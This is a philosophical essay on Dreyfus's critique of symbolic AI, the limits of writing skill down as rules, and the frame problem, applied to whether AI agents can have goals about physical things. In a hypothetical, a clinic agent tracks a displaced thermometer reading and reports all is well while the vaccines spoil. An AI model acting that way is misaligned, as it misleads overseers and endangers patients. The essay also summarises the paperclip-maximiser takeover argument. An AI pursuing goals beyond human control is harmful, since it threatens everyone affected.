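# Dreyfus's argument from skill and relevance, applied to AI goals about physical things

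## Dreyfus, language model agents and the question of physical goals

Hubert Dreyfus (1929–2017) was an American philosopher who argued, from the mid-1960s on, that human intelligence rests on bodily skill and on practical know-how that nobody can write down in full. The AI programs of the time worked only on what somebody had written down, so Dreyfus concluded that such programs would always lack much of everyday human competence, however fast computers became. Some people who doubt that advanced AI is dangerous have since extended his argument. They say that a machine with no body and no practical know-how cannot have goals about physical things at all, so fears about what it might try to do to the physical world are overstated. Dreyfus did not say this explicitly. Whether it follows from what he did say is a separate question, as is whether any of it holds for current AI systems, which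 work quite differently from the ones he studied.

### Dreyfus and symbolic AI

Dreyfus came to AI from philosophy. As a student at Harvard he became passionate about Martin Heidegger, the German philosopher whose *Being and Time* treats practical dealing with the world as more basic than theory about it. In the University of California Academic Senate's memorial *Hubert Dreyfus* (2020), his Berkeley colleague Hans Sluga writes that the central idea in Dreyfus's reading of Heidegger is that knowing how comes before knowing that. Cyclists, for example, know how to stay upright, but very few could say how they do it.

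In the early 1960s Dreyfus was teaching theories of knowledge and perception at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). According to *Hubert Dreyfus* (Brey, 2001), his students told him that computers had made those theories obsolete, since Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory at MIT was about to build a machine that could know and perceive on its own. Dreyfus's brother Stuart was a computer specialist at the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organisation in California. RAND hired Dreyfus through Stuart as a consultant to assess its AI programme, led by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon. Newell and Simon objected vigorously to what he wrote, but RAND released it anyway.

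Newell, Simon and Minsky all worked in symbolic AI, the approach that dominated the field until the 1980s. It starts from the idea of a representation, which is anything that carries information about something else. A photograph of a dog and the word "dog" are both representations, but the word is a symbol because its link to dogs is arbitrary rather than based on resemblance. According to Brey, symbolic AI assumes that an intelligent system stores its information in symbols and transforms them by formal rules, which depend only on a symbol's form and not on its meaning.

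A rule-based program for a refrigerator might contain the line "if TEMP is greater than 8, print ALARM". The computer finds the number stored under TEMP, compares it with 8, and prints a word if the number is greater. It would do the same if TEMP stood for a share price. On the symbolic view, intelligence is a very large number of such operations, well organised. In their joint history of the field, Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus report that by 1955 Newell and Simon had concluded that a computer's strings of bits could stand for anything, including features of the real world. If that is right, a program can deal with vaccines as readily as with numbers, provided somebody supplies the symbols and the rules.

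In 1957 Simon predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, would prove an important new mathematical theorem and would write music that critics valued, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of programs. Dreyfus (1965) compared these forecasts with the record in his RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and repeatedly found early, dramatic success followed by unexpected trouble. The chess program of Newell, Simon and J. C. Shaw lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Dreyfus traced a geometry program's proof to Pappus, around the year 300, although an admirer had claimed that the greatest mathematicians of two thousand years had missed it. He considered machine translation the clearest failure, after five government agencies had spent about 16 million dollars on it.

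Some of this is out of date. A computer beat the reigning world chess champion in a match in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline. But Dreyfus had only reported that no program yet played even amateur chess. The lasting part of the paper is its diagnosis. He thought the scattered difficulties had a common source. People, unlike the programs, keep a marginal awareness of much that they are not attending to, tell what is essential from what is incidental, and tolerate ambiguity without first listing every possible reading. He sorted intelligent activity into four types and granted that programmers could handle two of them. He wrote that AI would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort" to handle the other two, with the human brain as the only existing prototype.

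That last concession matters more now than it did in 1965. Dreyfus's target was a particular way of building a thinking machine.

### The later texts

Dreyfus (1972) turned the paper into a book, *What Computers Can't Do*, which traced the opposing view back to Plato. Plato held that people who cannot state what they know in explicit definitions do not know it, so a cook who works by taste has no knowledge of cooking. Leibniz noticed that most of the skill in the trades was still unwritten, but he was confident that someone could write it down, because he thought practice was "just another theory more complex and particular". Dreyfus saw symbolic AI as an attempt to do what Leibniz had thought possible, and he believed Leibniz was wrong.

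The book's later chapters offer his alternative. One deals with the role of the body in intelligent behaviour, and another presents a person's situation as a function of human needs. In the chapter on the body, Dreyfus remarks that AI theorists had little choice but to leave the body out of their account of intelligence, since the computer plainly did not have one. Anthony Oettinger, the Harvard computer scientist who wrote the preface to the 1972 book, summed up by saying that digital computers are limited less by the lack of a mind than by the lack of a body. People focus on what is relevant around them and ignore countless things that are not, and on Dreyfus's account they can do so because they have bodies with a practised, unanalysed mastery of their surroundings. Sceptics who borrow from him tend to omit that he saw no reason in principle why somebody could not build an artificial embodied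 agent with this ability, if its components were sufficiently like those of a human being.

Dreyfus returned to the argument in *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), which kept the 1972 chapter titles and added two long introductions, one from 1979 and one new. According to the book's page at Penguin Random House, the new introduction assesses neural networks, which had by then begun to displace the rule-based approach. In 2007, Dreyfus argued that researchers who had accepted his criticisms and tried to build AI based on Heidegger's philosophy had also failed.

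### Neural networks, language models and agents

A neural network is a program made up of many simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. To train a network to tell cats from dogs, engineers feed it labelled pictures and measure its errors, and an algorithm adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce them. Nobody writes a rule about ears or snouts. Dreyfus and Dreyfus call this approach the old rival of the symbolic one. The symbolic school took problem solving as its model of intelligence and used logic, while the other school took learning as its model and used statistics.

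A neural network still runs on a digital computer, and multiplying and adding weights is as formal a procedure as anything Newell and Simon wrote. But the program's rules are rules of arithmetic, and none of them refers to things in the world, such as cats. So it is hard to say whether a neural network is the kind of machine Dreyfus was attacking in 1965 or the different kind he said the field would have to wait for.

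A language model is a neural network trained on a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. Given the words "store the vaccines in the", it assigns a high probability to "refrigerator" and a low one to "oven". Developers then train it further to respond helpfully to instructions. Many current models also accept images, but a basic language model takes in and produces only text, and what it has learned about refrigerators comes from what people have written about them.

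A language model agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Ordinary software gives the model an instruction and a description of the available tools. The model produces text, and if that text contains a request to use a tool, such as sending a particular e-mail, the software carries out the request, adds the result to the text, and returns it all to the model. The loop continues until the model outputs a message that the job is done, or until a person or a preset limit stops it. The model's text can have physical consequences, as when an e-mailed order leads a supplier to deliver goods.

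### Three claims

People who invoke Dreyfus against AI often run together claims that need different evidence.

The rules claim is that nobody can state everyday know-how in full as facts and rules.

The relevance claim is that a system without embodied know-how cannot cope with open-ended changes in what is relevant.

The goal claim is that such a system cannot have goals about physical things.

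Dreyfus made the rules claim and the relevance claim. Others extended his work to reach the goal claim, which needs further premises about what it takes for a goal to concern a thing.

The rules claim is about what people can put into words or code, so it could be true even if a machine acquired the know-how some other way. The relevance claim makes the testable prediction that, in situations where the important facts keep changing, a disembodied system will go wrong in ways a person would not. The goal claim is harder to test, because two systems might behave identically while people still disagreed about what, if anything, either was aiming at. One can consistently accept the rules claim and reject the other two. One can also think that events have refuted the relevance claim but not the goal claim, though anyone who based the goal claim on the relevance claim would then need another argument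 for it.

### Why goals about physical things matter

Many arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe assume a system that tries to bring about some state of the physical world. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reduce the standard argument to two premises. The first is that AI far more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. The second, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, is that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Bostrom's examples of strange goals are counting grains of sand and maximising paperclips. A powerful enough system that pursued such a goal without restraint could cause human extinction as a side effect.

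Wanting more paperclips is a goal about physical things. If the goal claim is true, a machine without a body and the know-how that goes with it cannot have that goal, however intelligent it becomes. The orthogonality thesis would then fail, for that kind of machine, on exactly the goals that make the argument frightening.

Müller and Cannon object to a different part of the argument. They think it uses "intelligence" in two senses: the first premise requires a general kind that includes reflecting on one's goals, and the second requires a merely instrumental kind, skill at reaching whatever goal is given. One of their points is close to Dreyfus's. They note that a chess program contains no information about the world beyond the board, or even about what the pieces look like, and ask how it could ever step outside the game and become a danger. This is a fair question about a chess program,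 but it has less force against an agent with an e-mail account, which its owners have deliberately connected to the world.

Another reply is that the goal claim, even if true, is not reassuring. Philosophers use the word "intentionality" for the way a thought or a goal is about something. In a note that Müller and Cannon quote, Bostrom says that a superintelligent machine could have true intentionality but that the question seems irrelevant to his concerns. His reason is presumably that a machine that only behaves as if it wanted paperclips would use up just as much steel. Anyone who offers the goal claim as reassurance therefore has to show both that it is true and that its truth would affect what the machine does.

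### The vaccines in the refrigerator

Paperclip maximisers are far from anything that exists, and a smaller case is easier to think about. Suppose a clinic gives a language model agent an e-mail account, a purchasing account with a spending limit, and control of the thermostat on the clinic's vaccine refrigerator. The thermostat also reports the temperature. The clinic's manager types one instruction: keep the vaccines between 2 and 8 °C. This is the usual range for refrigerated vaccines. Warmth spoils them, and freezing ruins some.

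For a few weeks the agent does little except issue a command to lower the setting when the reported temperature rises towards 8. A one-line rule could do the same. Then the electricity company sends an e-mail about a six-hour power cut on Saturday, without mentioning vaccines or refrigerators. The agent orders an insulated box and some ice packs, and writes to the nurse on duty to ask her to move the stock on Saturday morning and keep the vials from touching the ice. Experiments would have to show whether real agents can do this reliably, but suppose that this one does.

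The manager did not write any of that into the instruction, and could not have listed every event that might call for something similar. The rules claim and the relevance claim bear on this part of the case. The goal claim raises the stranger question of what the agent's goal is about.

The agent's record fits several readings of its goal. The most natural is that its activity is directed at the vaccines, since the instruction mentions them and everything the agent did makes sense on that reading. But its activity may instead be directed at the number that the thermostat reports, or only at producing the text that a conscientious assistant would produce at that point. As long as the temperature probe sits beside the vials, the reported number and the vaccines' temperature rise and fall together, so the agent's behavior doesn't show whether it is directed at the number or the vaccines.

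A case where the logged temperature differs from the vaccines' temperature can help show which of the two the agent's goal is about. Suppose a cleaner knocks the probe loose and puts it back in the staff's lunch refrigerator by mistake. The log shows a steady 5 °C while the vaccines warm to 15 °C. That afternoon, in an e-mail about something else, the nurse mentions that the vaccine boxes felt warm. If the agent still reports that all is well, its goal seems to be about the number in the log. If it questions the reading and asks her to check the probe, its goal seems more likely to be about the vaccines. Somebody who holds the goal claim can accept all this and still deny that the second agent has a goal about vaccines, on the ground that it has merely produced better text.

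A pharmacist in another city could be given the same instruction and tools, and she would never touch the refrigerator either. Nobody would doubt that her goal is about the vaccines, so working at a distance through e-mails and readings cannot disqualify the agent. The defender of the goal claim has to point to something else about her, such as a lifetime of handling things or a body that can fall ill, and explain why her goal could not be about vaccines without it, when it might only help her look after them. The other side must explain what connects the agent's goal to the vials in that refrigerator. Unlike the pharmacist, the agent has never held a vial, and it is not obvious what the connection could be apart from the understanding of the people who wrote its training text and those who read its e-mails.

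## Why Dreyfus held that skill cannot be written down as rules

A nurse who has packed vaccines into insulated boxes for years could write a page of instructions for a new colleague. She might tell him to put the ice packs at the sides, keep cardboard between the ice and the vials, and close the lid quickly. She probably would not mention how hard to push a carton that almost fits, or how a vial feels when it is about to slip from a wet glove. Even if he asked, she might be unable to explain these things. Dreyfus held that this part of her skill had never consisted of instructions, so she had none to write down. The rules claim extends this point to everyday know-how in general.

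Dreyfus supported the claim by describing what skilled activity is like for the person doing it, and by arguing that nobody can apply a rule without some know-how that is not itself a rule. His description drew on Heidegger and on Maurice Merleau-Ponty, a French philosopher who made the body central to his account of perception.

### Terms for skilled activity

Coping means dealing with things skillfully and mostly without reflection. Examples are walking, hammering and opening a window, which people often do while thinking about something else.

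The background is the bodily and social know-how that people take for granted in both coping and explicit thought. Someone who steps into a lift with a stranger stops at a suitable distance and turns to face the door. Few people have heard a rule about this, and the suitable distance varies with the size of the lift, the number of passengers and the country.

A solicitation is a situation's pull on a skilled person towards a particular response. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, gives the example of someone leaving a room. She goes out through the door without noticing an object, classifying it as a door and inferring that she could leave through it. An onlooker can correctly say that she used the door as a door, but on Dreyfus's account she experienced only the pull towards going out, not the door itself.

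Merleau-Ponty's intentional arc is the loop between what a person has learned to do and how the world looks to her. A visitor to a city sees a street with some shops, while a resident sees the quick way to the station. The resident sees this without consulting a map in her head, because her earlier walks have changed how the street looks to her, and the next walk will change it a little more. Dreyfus says the body stores skills as dispositions to respond to solicitations, not as representations in the mind.

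Maximal grip is the best hold that someone can get on a situation, with the senses or with the hands, and Merleau-Ponty thought that skilled people constantly move towards it. A nurse who wants to read the small print on a vial turns it towards the light and shifts it until the letters are clear. She could not have named the right angle or distance beforehand. She only feels whether the view is getting better or worse. Dreyfus concludes that she can move towards her goal without a mental representation of it. Her movements can therefore have a direction without an explicit goal, meaning one represented in a sentence or a plan.

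### Heidegger's hammer

Suppose a programmer wants to tell a computer what a hammer is. She enters its weight, materials and shape. These facts don't cover what people do with hammers, so she adds that its function is hammering. Dreyfus reports that Minsky expected a few million facts of this kind, including facts about function, to give machines common sense.

Heidegger had already objected to a similar proposal in philosophy, that we start with bare objects and then attach values to them. He thought an attached value is just one more bare fact. Dreyfus applied this objection to the hammer, arguing that describing it as "for hammering" leaves out its relation to nails and other equipment, the point of building things, and the skill that hammering takes.

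A carpenter knows that this hammer is too heavy for a picture frame, that the heel of a boot can drive in a tent peg, and that hammering at six in the morning will disturb the neighbours. The programmer can add each of these facts to the entry for the hammer, but she then needs entries for picture frames, boots and neighbours, which will be incomplete in the same way. Even someone who memorised all the entries might be unable to drive a nail straight.

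Heidegger called equipment ready-to-hand when the person using it encounters it as something for a task rather than as an object with properties. Dreyfus at first took the term to name a class of objects, but by 2007 he thought that Heidegger, at his best, would deny that a hammer lying in a drawer is ready-to-hand. For a carpenter at work, the hammer is a solicitation to act, and she stops noticing it as a separate thing.

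The example suggests that a short entry cannot work, but a defender of symbolic AI can always propose a longer one. Dreyfus relied on an argument about rules in general to rule out entries of any length.

### The regress of rules

The argument has four steps:

- Experts respond to situations without consulting rules.
- A rule has no effect until someone applies it, and applying it takes know-how about the situation.
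- If that know-how consisted of further rules, applying those would take know-how as well, and so on without end.
- People do manage to apply rules, so some of their know-how does not consist of rules.

*Dreyfus on AI* (Sharkey, 2023) quotes an example that shows how the regress starts. "Stay near me" can mean "press up against me" when a parent says it to a child in a crowd, and "stand one mile away" when one astronaut says it to another on the moon. Someone might add a second rule that "near" means within arm's reach in a crowd. The child must then tell whether a school playground counts as a crowd, and a third rule about playgrounds would raise a similar question. In practice the regress stops early, because the child just sees that this is a place for holding hands.

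The last three steps already imply that some know-how does not consist of rules. That is enough for the rules claim, which says only that nobody can state know-how *in full*. But the result would be uninteresting if the only exception were something as small as the ability to recognise a red light. Dreyfus believed that most everyday skill lies outside the rules, and he needs the step about experts to show this.

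A computer's instructions also have to stop somewhere, so the regress alone does not separate people from computers. A processor adds two numbers because its circuits do so, without looking up a rule for obeying the instruction to add. Dreyfus and defenders of symbolic AI therefore agree that rule-following ends in something else, but they disagree about what that is. In a symbolic program, the regress ends in a small set of operations that work the same way in every context. Dreyfus denied that anyone could build everyday understanding from context-independent rules, and said that for people the regress ends in concrete human practice, an idea he took from Ludwig Wittgenstein.

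The philosopher Bernard Williams, who reviewed Dreyfus's 1972 book for The New York Review of Books, found this hard to assess. He accepted that there are facts about how people "just go on", but wanted to know whether they were facts about a culture, about individual psychology or about the human species. Whichever they are, he saw no reason to think they couldn't be explained. And if someone can explain them, someone may be able to model them in a machine.

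In the 1965 paper, Dreyfus also gave a version of the argument based on circularity. He wrote that the meaning of each word depends on the context, while the context depends on the meanings of the words, so a computer would have to settle each before the other. Seymour Papert (1968), a mathematician at MIT, answered with an example from school algebra in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. In the equations *x* + *y* = 101 and *x* − *y* = 99, neither *x* nor *y* can be settled before the other, but adding the equations gives 2*x* = 200, so *x* is 100 and *y* is 1.

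Papert also pointed out that programmers routinely define things in terms of themselves. For example, the factorial of a number *n* is *n* times the factorial of *n* − 1. This definition works because it also states that the factorial of 0 is 1. He suggested that a chess program could define danger in the same way, with the danger to one piece depending on the danger to others.

This shows that mutual dependence is not an obstacle in itself, but the argument works less well for "stay near me". The symbols in the two equations already have fixed meanings, and somebody has supplied the case where the factorial stops. A child in a playground has no such equations, and Dreyfus complained that nobody knew how to write them.

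### Five stages and a chess game

Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus gave their fullest account of expertise in *Mind over Machine* (1986), when expert systems were in fashion. Engineers built these programs by asking specialists for their rules and writing them down. A famous early example was MYCIN, which diagnosed blood infections. The sociologist Harry Collins also argued against such systems, saying that they cannot hold knowledge embedded in social practice, as *Where Polanyi Meets Galois* (2026) recounts. The Dreyfus brothers looked instead at how an individual adult acquires a skill. They distinguished five stages, and driving illustrates all of them.

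In *The Five-Stage Model of Adult Skill Acquisition*, Stuart Dreyfus (2004) explains that an instructor must first break a task into features that a novice can recognise without experience. The novice then follows rules about those features. A novice driver, for example, changes gear when the speedometer shows a certain speed, even halfway up a hill. An advanced beginner has driven in real traffic and also uses cues that the rules left out, such as the sound of a straining engine. A competent driver faces more features than he can attend to, so he chooses a goal and uses it to decide which ones matter.

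At the proficient stage, the driver no longer has to work out what matters. He feels at once that he is entering a wet bend too fast, but he still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. An expert lifts his foot off the accelerator without deciding to.

Masís, in *The Dreyfus-Searle Debate on Welterkennen*, cites a passage in the book where the brothers suggest that experts can tell apart far more situations than they have words for. A rule of the form "if the situation is like this, do that" has to describe the situation. Where the expert has no description, she cannot write the rule, even if she responds in the same way every time. This supports the claim about rules without relying on a regress. It leaves open whether the rule could be written in terms the expert has never thought of.

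The brothers also ran an experiment in which Julio Kaplan, an international master, played chess at about five seconds a move while adding up numbers he heard at about one a second. He more than held his own over a series of games against a slightly weaker, master-level player. The brothers inferred that the adding took up almost all his capacity for analysis, so his fluent play must have come from something else.

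One such test is very weak evidence. Its only subject, Kaplan, was stronger than his opponent, so he could have played noticeably worse than usual and still won. A fair test would use many players and compare each one's moves with and without the adding. Adding may also leave gaps long enough for a quick thought about the board. Even a perfect test would show only that Kaplan did not need *conscious* analysis. If he was following rules unconsciously, the adding might not have disturbed him either.

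Other evidence on time pressure is mixed. Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) repeat his earlier argument that strong masters still play at expert level with ten seconds a move, so calculating far ahead cannot be crucial to their skill. When Garry Kasparov played several opponents at once, with less time for each move, his performance fell from a rating of 2750 to 2646. Herbert Simon and the psychologist Fernand Gobet called the drop slight. Van Harreveld, Wagenmakers and van der Maas (2007), in *The effects of time pressure on chess skill*, considered it significant, because a loss of that size would have moved the world's strongest player down to about sixtieth place. Both descriptions are fair, since Kasparov kept most of his strength with less time to think but lost enough to matter among top players.

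### Experts who deliberate

The philosopher Barbara Montero rejects the idea that experts act without thinking. In *Chess and the conscious mind* (2019), she argues that players deliberate consciously even when each has only one minute for the whole game. In earlier work with C. D. A. Evans, she argued that the so-called intuitive side of chess is also rational, in the sense that players can justify their moves. Kaplan himself taught a student at least one rule of play in the 1970s, which the student still remembered decades later.

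Dreyfus thought that when chess players calculate, they start from something they have noticed without calculating. Sharkey reproduces a report that Newell and Simon collected from a player thinking aloud. The player says that he notices an undefended rook and that there must be some way to exploit it, and only then works through particular moves. Dreyfus commented that the player had already "zeroed in" on the promising part of the board, and the player mentions no rule that led him there.

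Montero can reply that noticing and thinking are too closely mixed for either to come first. Gobet takes a middle position in *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, a commentary on her paper with Evans. He calls both sides too extreme and holds that chess expertise combines intuition with deliberate search, both guided by perception. That seems the most reasonable reading of the evidence. If it is right, Dreyfus exaggerated how thoughtless experts are, but his claim that skill cannot be written down as rules is weakened less. A player who deliberates and can justify her move afterwards has given reasons for that move in that position, but not a set of rules from which a beginner could have found it.

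### Rules that nobody notices

Most cognitive scientists would object that people follow the rules without being aware of them. Papert gave an example from vision. A clear blue sky looks continuous, although the retina that registers it is made up of separate cells. How a process feels is poor evidence of how it works. English speakers, for example, say "a big red ball" and hardly ever "a red big ball", but most of them could not state the rule.

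Simon's account of chess intuition is of this kind. He held that a master has learned to recognise a very large number of patterns of pieces, each of which brings a few plausible moves to mind. In effect, she has a huge list of if-then rules that she cannot recite. *Expertise and Intuition* contrasts this with Dreyfus's view that an expert intuitively takes in the situation as a whole. Simon's view has the advantage that researchers can program versions of it. Gobet and Campitelli report in *Intelligence and chess* that their work on expert players has led to several computational models.

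It is hard to tell from people's reports whether they think by following rules step by step, because the same report can fit both Dreyfus's view and the opposing one. Newell and Simon gave a man two rules of logic: from "A and B" one may infer A, and from "A and B" one may infer B. He said that he applied both together. Because their program needed a separate step for each rule, they supposed that he had covertly taken two steps as well. Dreyfus took the man at his word and said that he had grasped the symmetry of the expression and therefore used both rules at once.

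Dreyfus had a good reply to the general objection. Beginners do use rules, but practice might replace those rules with something else rather than make them unconscious. He compared assuming that experts still follow the rules to supposing that a child who has learned to ride a bicycle must now be using invisible training wheels. Unconscious rules are therefore only a hypothesis, and a smooth performance does not prove it. But his own alternative is a hypothesis too, and Papert was right that a description of how skill feels cannot decide between them.

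### McDowell and Searle

Two other philosophers agreed with Dreyfus that skilled people do not work through explicit rules, but disagreed about what they do instead.

John McDowell holds that adult human perception is conceptual throughout. What a person sees already has a form that she could use in a judgement, even if she never does. Someone who catches a frisbee without reflection still has a concept of what she is doing, and can say that she is catching it if anyone asks. Dreyfus thought this view added thought to an activity that contains none. He held that people share such coping with animals, and that concepts come in only when someone steps back from what she is doing.

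Bergamin (2016) defends a modified version of Dreyfus's position. He argues that what people experience in practical dealings must be translated before it can become the content of a concept. But he thinks Dreyfus understated how much conceptual and non-conceptual understanding depend on each other in humans, who learn to cope while learning a language. For example, a nurse who has learned what a "cold chain" is will be uneasy to see an open refrigerator door that a visitor would walk past.

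Dreyfus's claim that skill cannot be written down as rules does not depend on whether he or McDowell is right. Somebody can have the concept of standing too close, and act on it in every lift she enters, without being able to give a rule for how close is too close. If McDowell is right, Dreyfus must instead give up the idea that a layer of human skill is unaffected by language.

John Searle, Dreyfus's colleague at Berkeley, had his own theory of what he called the Background, a set of mental capacities that do not represent anything themselves but make all representing possible. Masís describes how close this looked to Dreyfus's view, and how the two men held joint seminars on the subject. Their relations soured after Dreyfus began to link Searle with Edmund Husserl, Heidegger's teacher, whose theory of mind Dreyfus regarded as a forerunner of symbolic AI.

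Searle used the example of a skier. A beginner follows the instruction to put her weight on the downhill ski, and later she no longer needs it. Searle thought practice had built up physical capacities, presumably pathways in the brain, that made the instruction irrelevant rather than unconscious. He and Dreyfus agreed on this, although Searle did not rely on Heidegger. But Searle also thought that the expert skier's action still has a content that determines what would count as success, such as getting to the bottom, while Dreyfus thought that absorbed coping needs only a sense of things going better or worse. This disagreement matters more to the goal claim than to the rules claim, because it concerns whether skilled activity must represent its goal.

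### Unstatable and uncomputable

A program may be able to do something that an expert can do but cannot explain. Papert imagined a sealed computer that sorts cubes into two stacks. People who watch it soon find rough descriptions of how it chooses, but perhaps never an exact one. If they read its program, they would find instructions for moving data about and nothing resembling "if six edges are seen". Nobody can formalise this machine's criterion, in the same sense in which people say that nobody can formalise the meaning of "game". Papert joked that an observer who did not know what was inside might conclude that "computers cannot be simulated by programs".

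Brey explains that Dreyfus distinguished two assumptions that he attributed to symbolic AI. The psychological assumption is that people think by following formal rules. The epistemological assumption is that all human knowledge can be expressed in formal rules that hold in every context, whether or not people think that way. If the epistemological assumption were true, a program could reproduce intelligent behaviour without following the process people use. Evidence about chess masters and drivers counts only against the psychological assumption, so Dreyfus needed the regress argument to attack the epistemological one.

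The regress counts against rules about hammers, crowds and playgrounds, but not against every possible program. Williams compared skilled behaviour to the movement of the planets, which scientists describe with differential equations although the planets do not solve any. Skilled behaviour might likewise follow no rules and still fit a theory that a computer could work through. Dreyfus saw no reason to believe such a theory was possible. But he himself mentioned the result that a digital computer can model any analogue theory, meaning one about continuously varying quantities, if the theory is precise enough. Williams admitted he could not understand how Dreyfus proposed to get round this result.

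Dreyfus accepted that the brain obeys physical laws, but part of his answer was that calculating its behaviour from those laws might be too much for any possible computer. Papert had already complained that Dreyfus's idea of computation left no room for numbers between "twenty" and "enormous". A neural network offers an alternative to both a list of facts about hammers and a simulation of every molecule in a carpenter's brain, since it contains neither.

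By 2007 Dreyfus treated it as an open question whether a computer could reproduce skill that cannot be written down as rules. He admired the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who had studied how rabbits learn smells. Freeman found that when a rabbit learned a new odour, its patterns of brain activity for all the others changed too, and he concluded that the brain does not store fixed representations as a symbolic program does. Dreyfus took this as a model of how experience could shape an animal's responses without stored rules. He then asked whether the same process could be modelled on a digital computer. He would have had no reason to ask this if he had thought that computers could not model anything that explicit rules fail to capture.

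Some recent writers accept that skill cannot be written down as rules but are still optimistic about machines. *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones* (2026) discusses Cook Ding, a butcher in the ancient Chinese *Zhuangzi* who guides his knife through the gaps between the joints. The paper argues that anyone who tried to list if-then rules for every combination of wrist angle, force and bone would inevitably fail. It credits the real breakthroughs in robot manipulation to machines that learn by trial and error or by imitation, without anyone writing such rules. The paper's argument doesn't show that failure is inevitable, but the robots are a fair example of machines partly acquiring a skill that engineers could not write down.

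*Mind over Machine* was aimed at engineers who hoped to capture a specialist's skill by interviewing her, and its argument is strong against them. But people who build neural networks do not need such interviews. *The Metaphysics We Train* (2026), which is sympathetic to Heidegger, grants that current networks appear to pick out relevant features without an endless series of rules about context. It objects instead that they calculate what is relevant without caring about any of it, which is no longer an objection about rules.

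## The frame problem and the problem of relevance

A program that reasons in logic can conclude only what follows from the statements in its memory. Suppose it has stored that a vial has a red cap and is in the refrigerator, and then receives a new statement that a nurse has moved the vial to an insulated box. Anyone would assume that the cap is still red, but the program cannot conclude this because it has no statement that moving a vial leaves the colour of its cap unchanged.

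John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes, who worked on logic-based AI, described this difficulty in 1969 and named it the frame problem. In the narrow sense, it is the question of how a program that reasons in logic can represent what an action leaves unchanged without listing it all. The obvious remedy is to list it all anyway, using statements that logicians call frame axioms. *The Frame Problem*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples that moving an object does not change its colour and that painting an object does not change its position.

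### Counting what stays the same

A small program might have 10 actions and 50 facts, with each action changing 2 of the facts. That makes 10 × 50 = 500 pairs of an action and a fact. In 10 × 2 = 20 of these pairs, the action changes the fact, so the programmer writes 20 statements of change. The other 480 pairs each need a statement of no change. With 20 actions and 100 facts, the statements of change only rise to 40, but the statements of no change rise to 1,960.

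The programmer would like to write a single rule that things stay as they are unless something shows otherwise. Classical logic does not allow this, because a new premise can add conclusions but never remove any. The rule would need an open-ended list of exceptions. For example, moving an object usually doesn't change its colour, but moving it into a pot of paint does. Researchers therefore developed logics in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion, which proved harder than it sounds.

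In 1991 Raymond Reiter published what his title called "a simple solution (sometimes)", which stays within classical logic. Instead of writing a statement for every pair, the programmer writes one for every fact *F*:

*F* is true after an action if and only if the action makes *F* true, or *F* was true before and the action does not make it false.

For the vial, this becomes the statement that the vial is in the refrigerator after an action if and only if the action put it there, or it was already there and the action did not take it out. That one statement covers all ten actions, including those that have nothing to do with vials. The program now needs about 50 statements, one for each fact, which together mention the 20 changes, and it no longer needs the 480 statements of no change. Logicians call the new statements successor-state axioms.

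Thielscher (1998) points out that these axioms solve only the representational side of the problem, which is how much somebody has to write down. After every action, the program may still have to check one by one that each fact still holds. Many symbolic programs avoid this by changing only the parts of their description that the action directly affects. Given refinements like this, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the narrow problem as more or less solved.

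The saving depends on the words "if and only if", which require the programmer to have listed every action that could put the vial in the refrigerator or take it out. Brachman and Levesque (2005) note in their teaching slides that the basic version of this formalism covers only known actions, with no hidden or unnamed events, and cannot represent two things happening at once. The cleaner who put the clinic's temperature probe in the lunch refrigerator did something nobody had listed. More elaborate versions relax some of these limits, but somebody must still decide which facts and actions to include.

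Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind, showed how much depends on that decision. He defined a "fridgeon" as any particle at a time when his refrigerator is on, so switching it off changes a fact about every particle in the universe. Logic can state this change briefly, even though nobody would put fridgeons on a list of 50 facts. The assumption that an action leaves most things unchanged is therefore true only of a sensible list of facts, and the logic does not supply that list.

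### Dennett's robots and Fodor's open-ended beliefs

In *Cognitive Wheels* (1984), the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced a wider version of the problem with a story about three robots. The first robot, R1, learns that its spare battery is in a room with a time bomb. The battery is on a wagon, so R1 pulls the wagon out of the room. The bomb is on the wagon too, and R1 has this fact in its memory, but it has not worked out that pulling the wagon will bring the bomb along.

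The designers then build R1D1, which deduces the side effects of a plan before acting on it. The bomb goes off when R1D1 has just proved that pulling the wagon out will not change the colour of the walls and has begun a proof about how many times the wheels will turn. Their next robot, R2D1, labels each implication as relevant or irrelevant and ignores the irrelevant ones. Its bomb also goes off while it is still outside the room, adding thousands of implications to the list of those it must ignore.

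R2D1 has to consider each implication to dismiss it. The philosopher Michael Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, describes the same problem for memory. A system cannot judge whether a stored item is relevant before retrieving it, but retrieving everything to judge it is the work the system needs to avoid.

This is the relevance problem, the difficulty of finding what bears on the present situation among everything a system knows. Successor-state axioms do not solve it. They would let R1D1's designers state more briefly that pulling a wagon does not change the walls, but the robot would still need a way to think about the bomb and not the walls.

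Dennett remarked that many of Dreyfus's 1972 complaints about AI came close to the frame problem, although Dreyfus had not named it. Dennett refused to treat the problem as evidence against AI. Anyone who believes that thinking is a physical process has to explain how people overcome it, and Dennett credited AI with discovering a difficulty that generations of philosophers had missed. His example was making a midnight snack. He does it without effort, yet he would act differently if he were told that the turkey was poisoned or that the knife was too fragile to spread mayonnaise. His behaviour is sensitive to an enormous number of facts that he never thinks about.

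Fodor argued that nobody can set a limit in advance on which facts are relevant. He compared everyday belief with scientific theory, where a finding in one field may unexpectedly count for or against a hypothesis in another. In the clinic, a seemingly unrelated notice about a school sports day is relevant to the vaccines if the nurse who was going to move the stock on Saturday has a child at that school.

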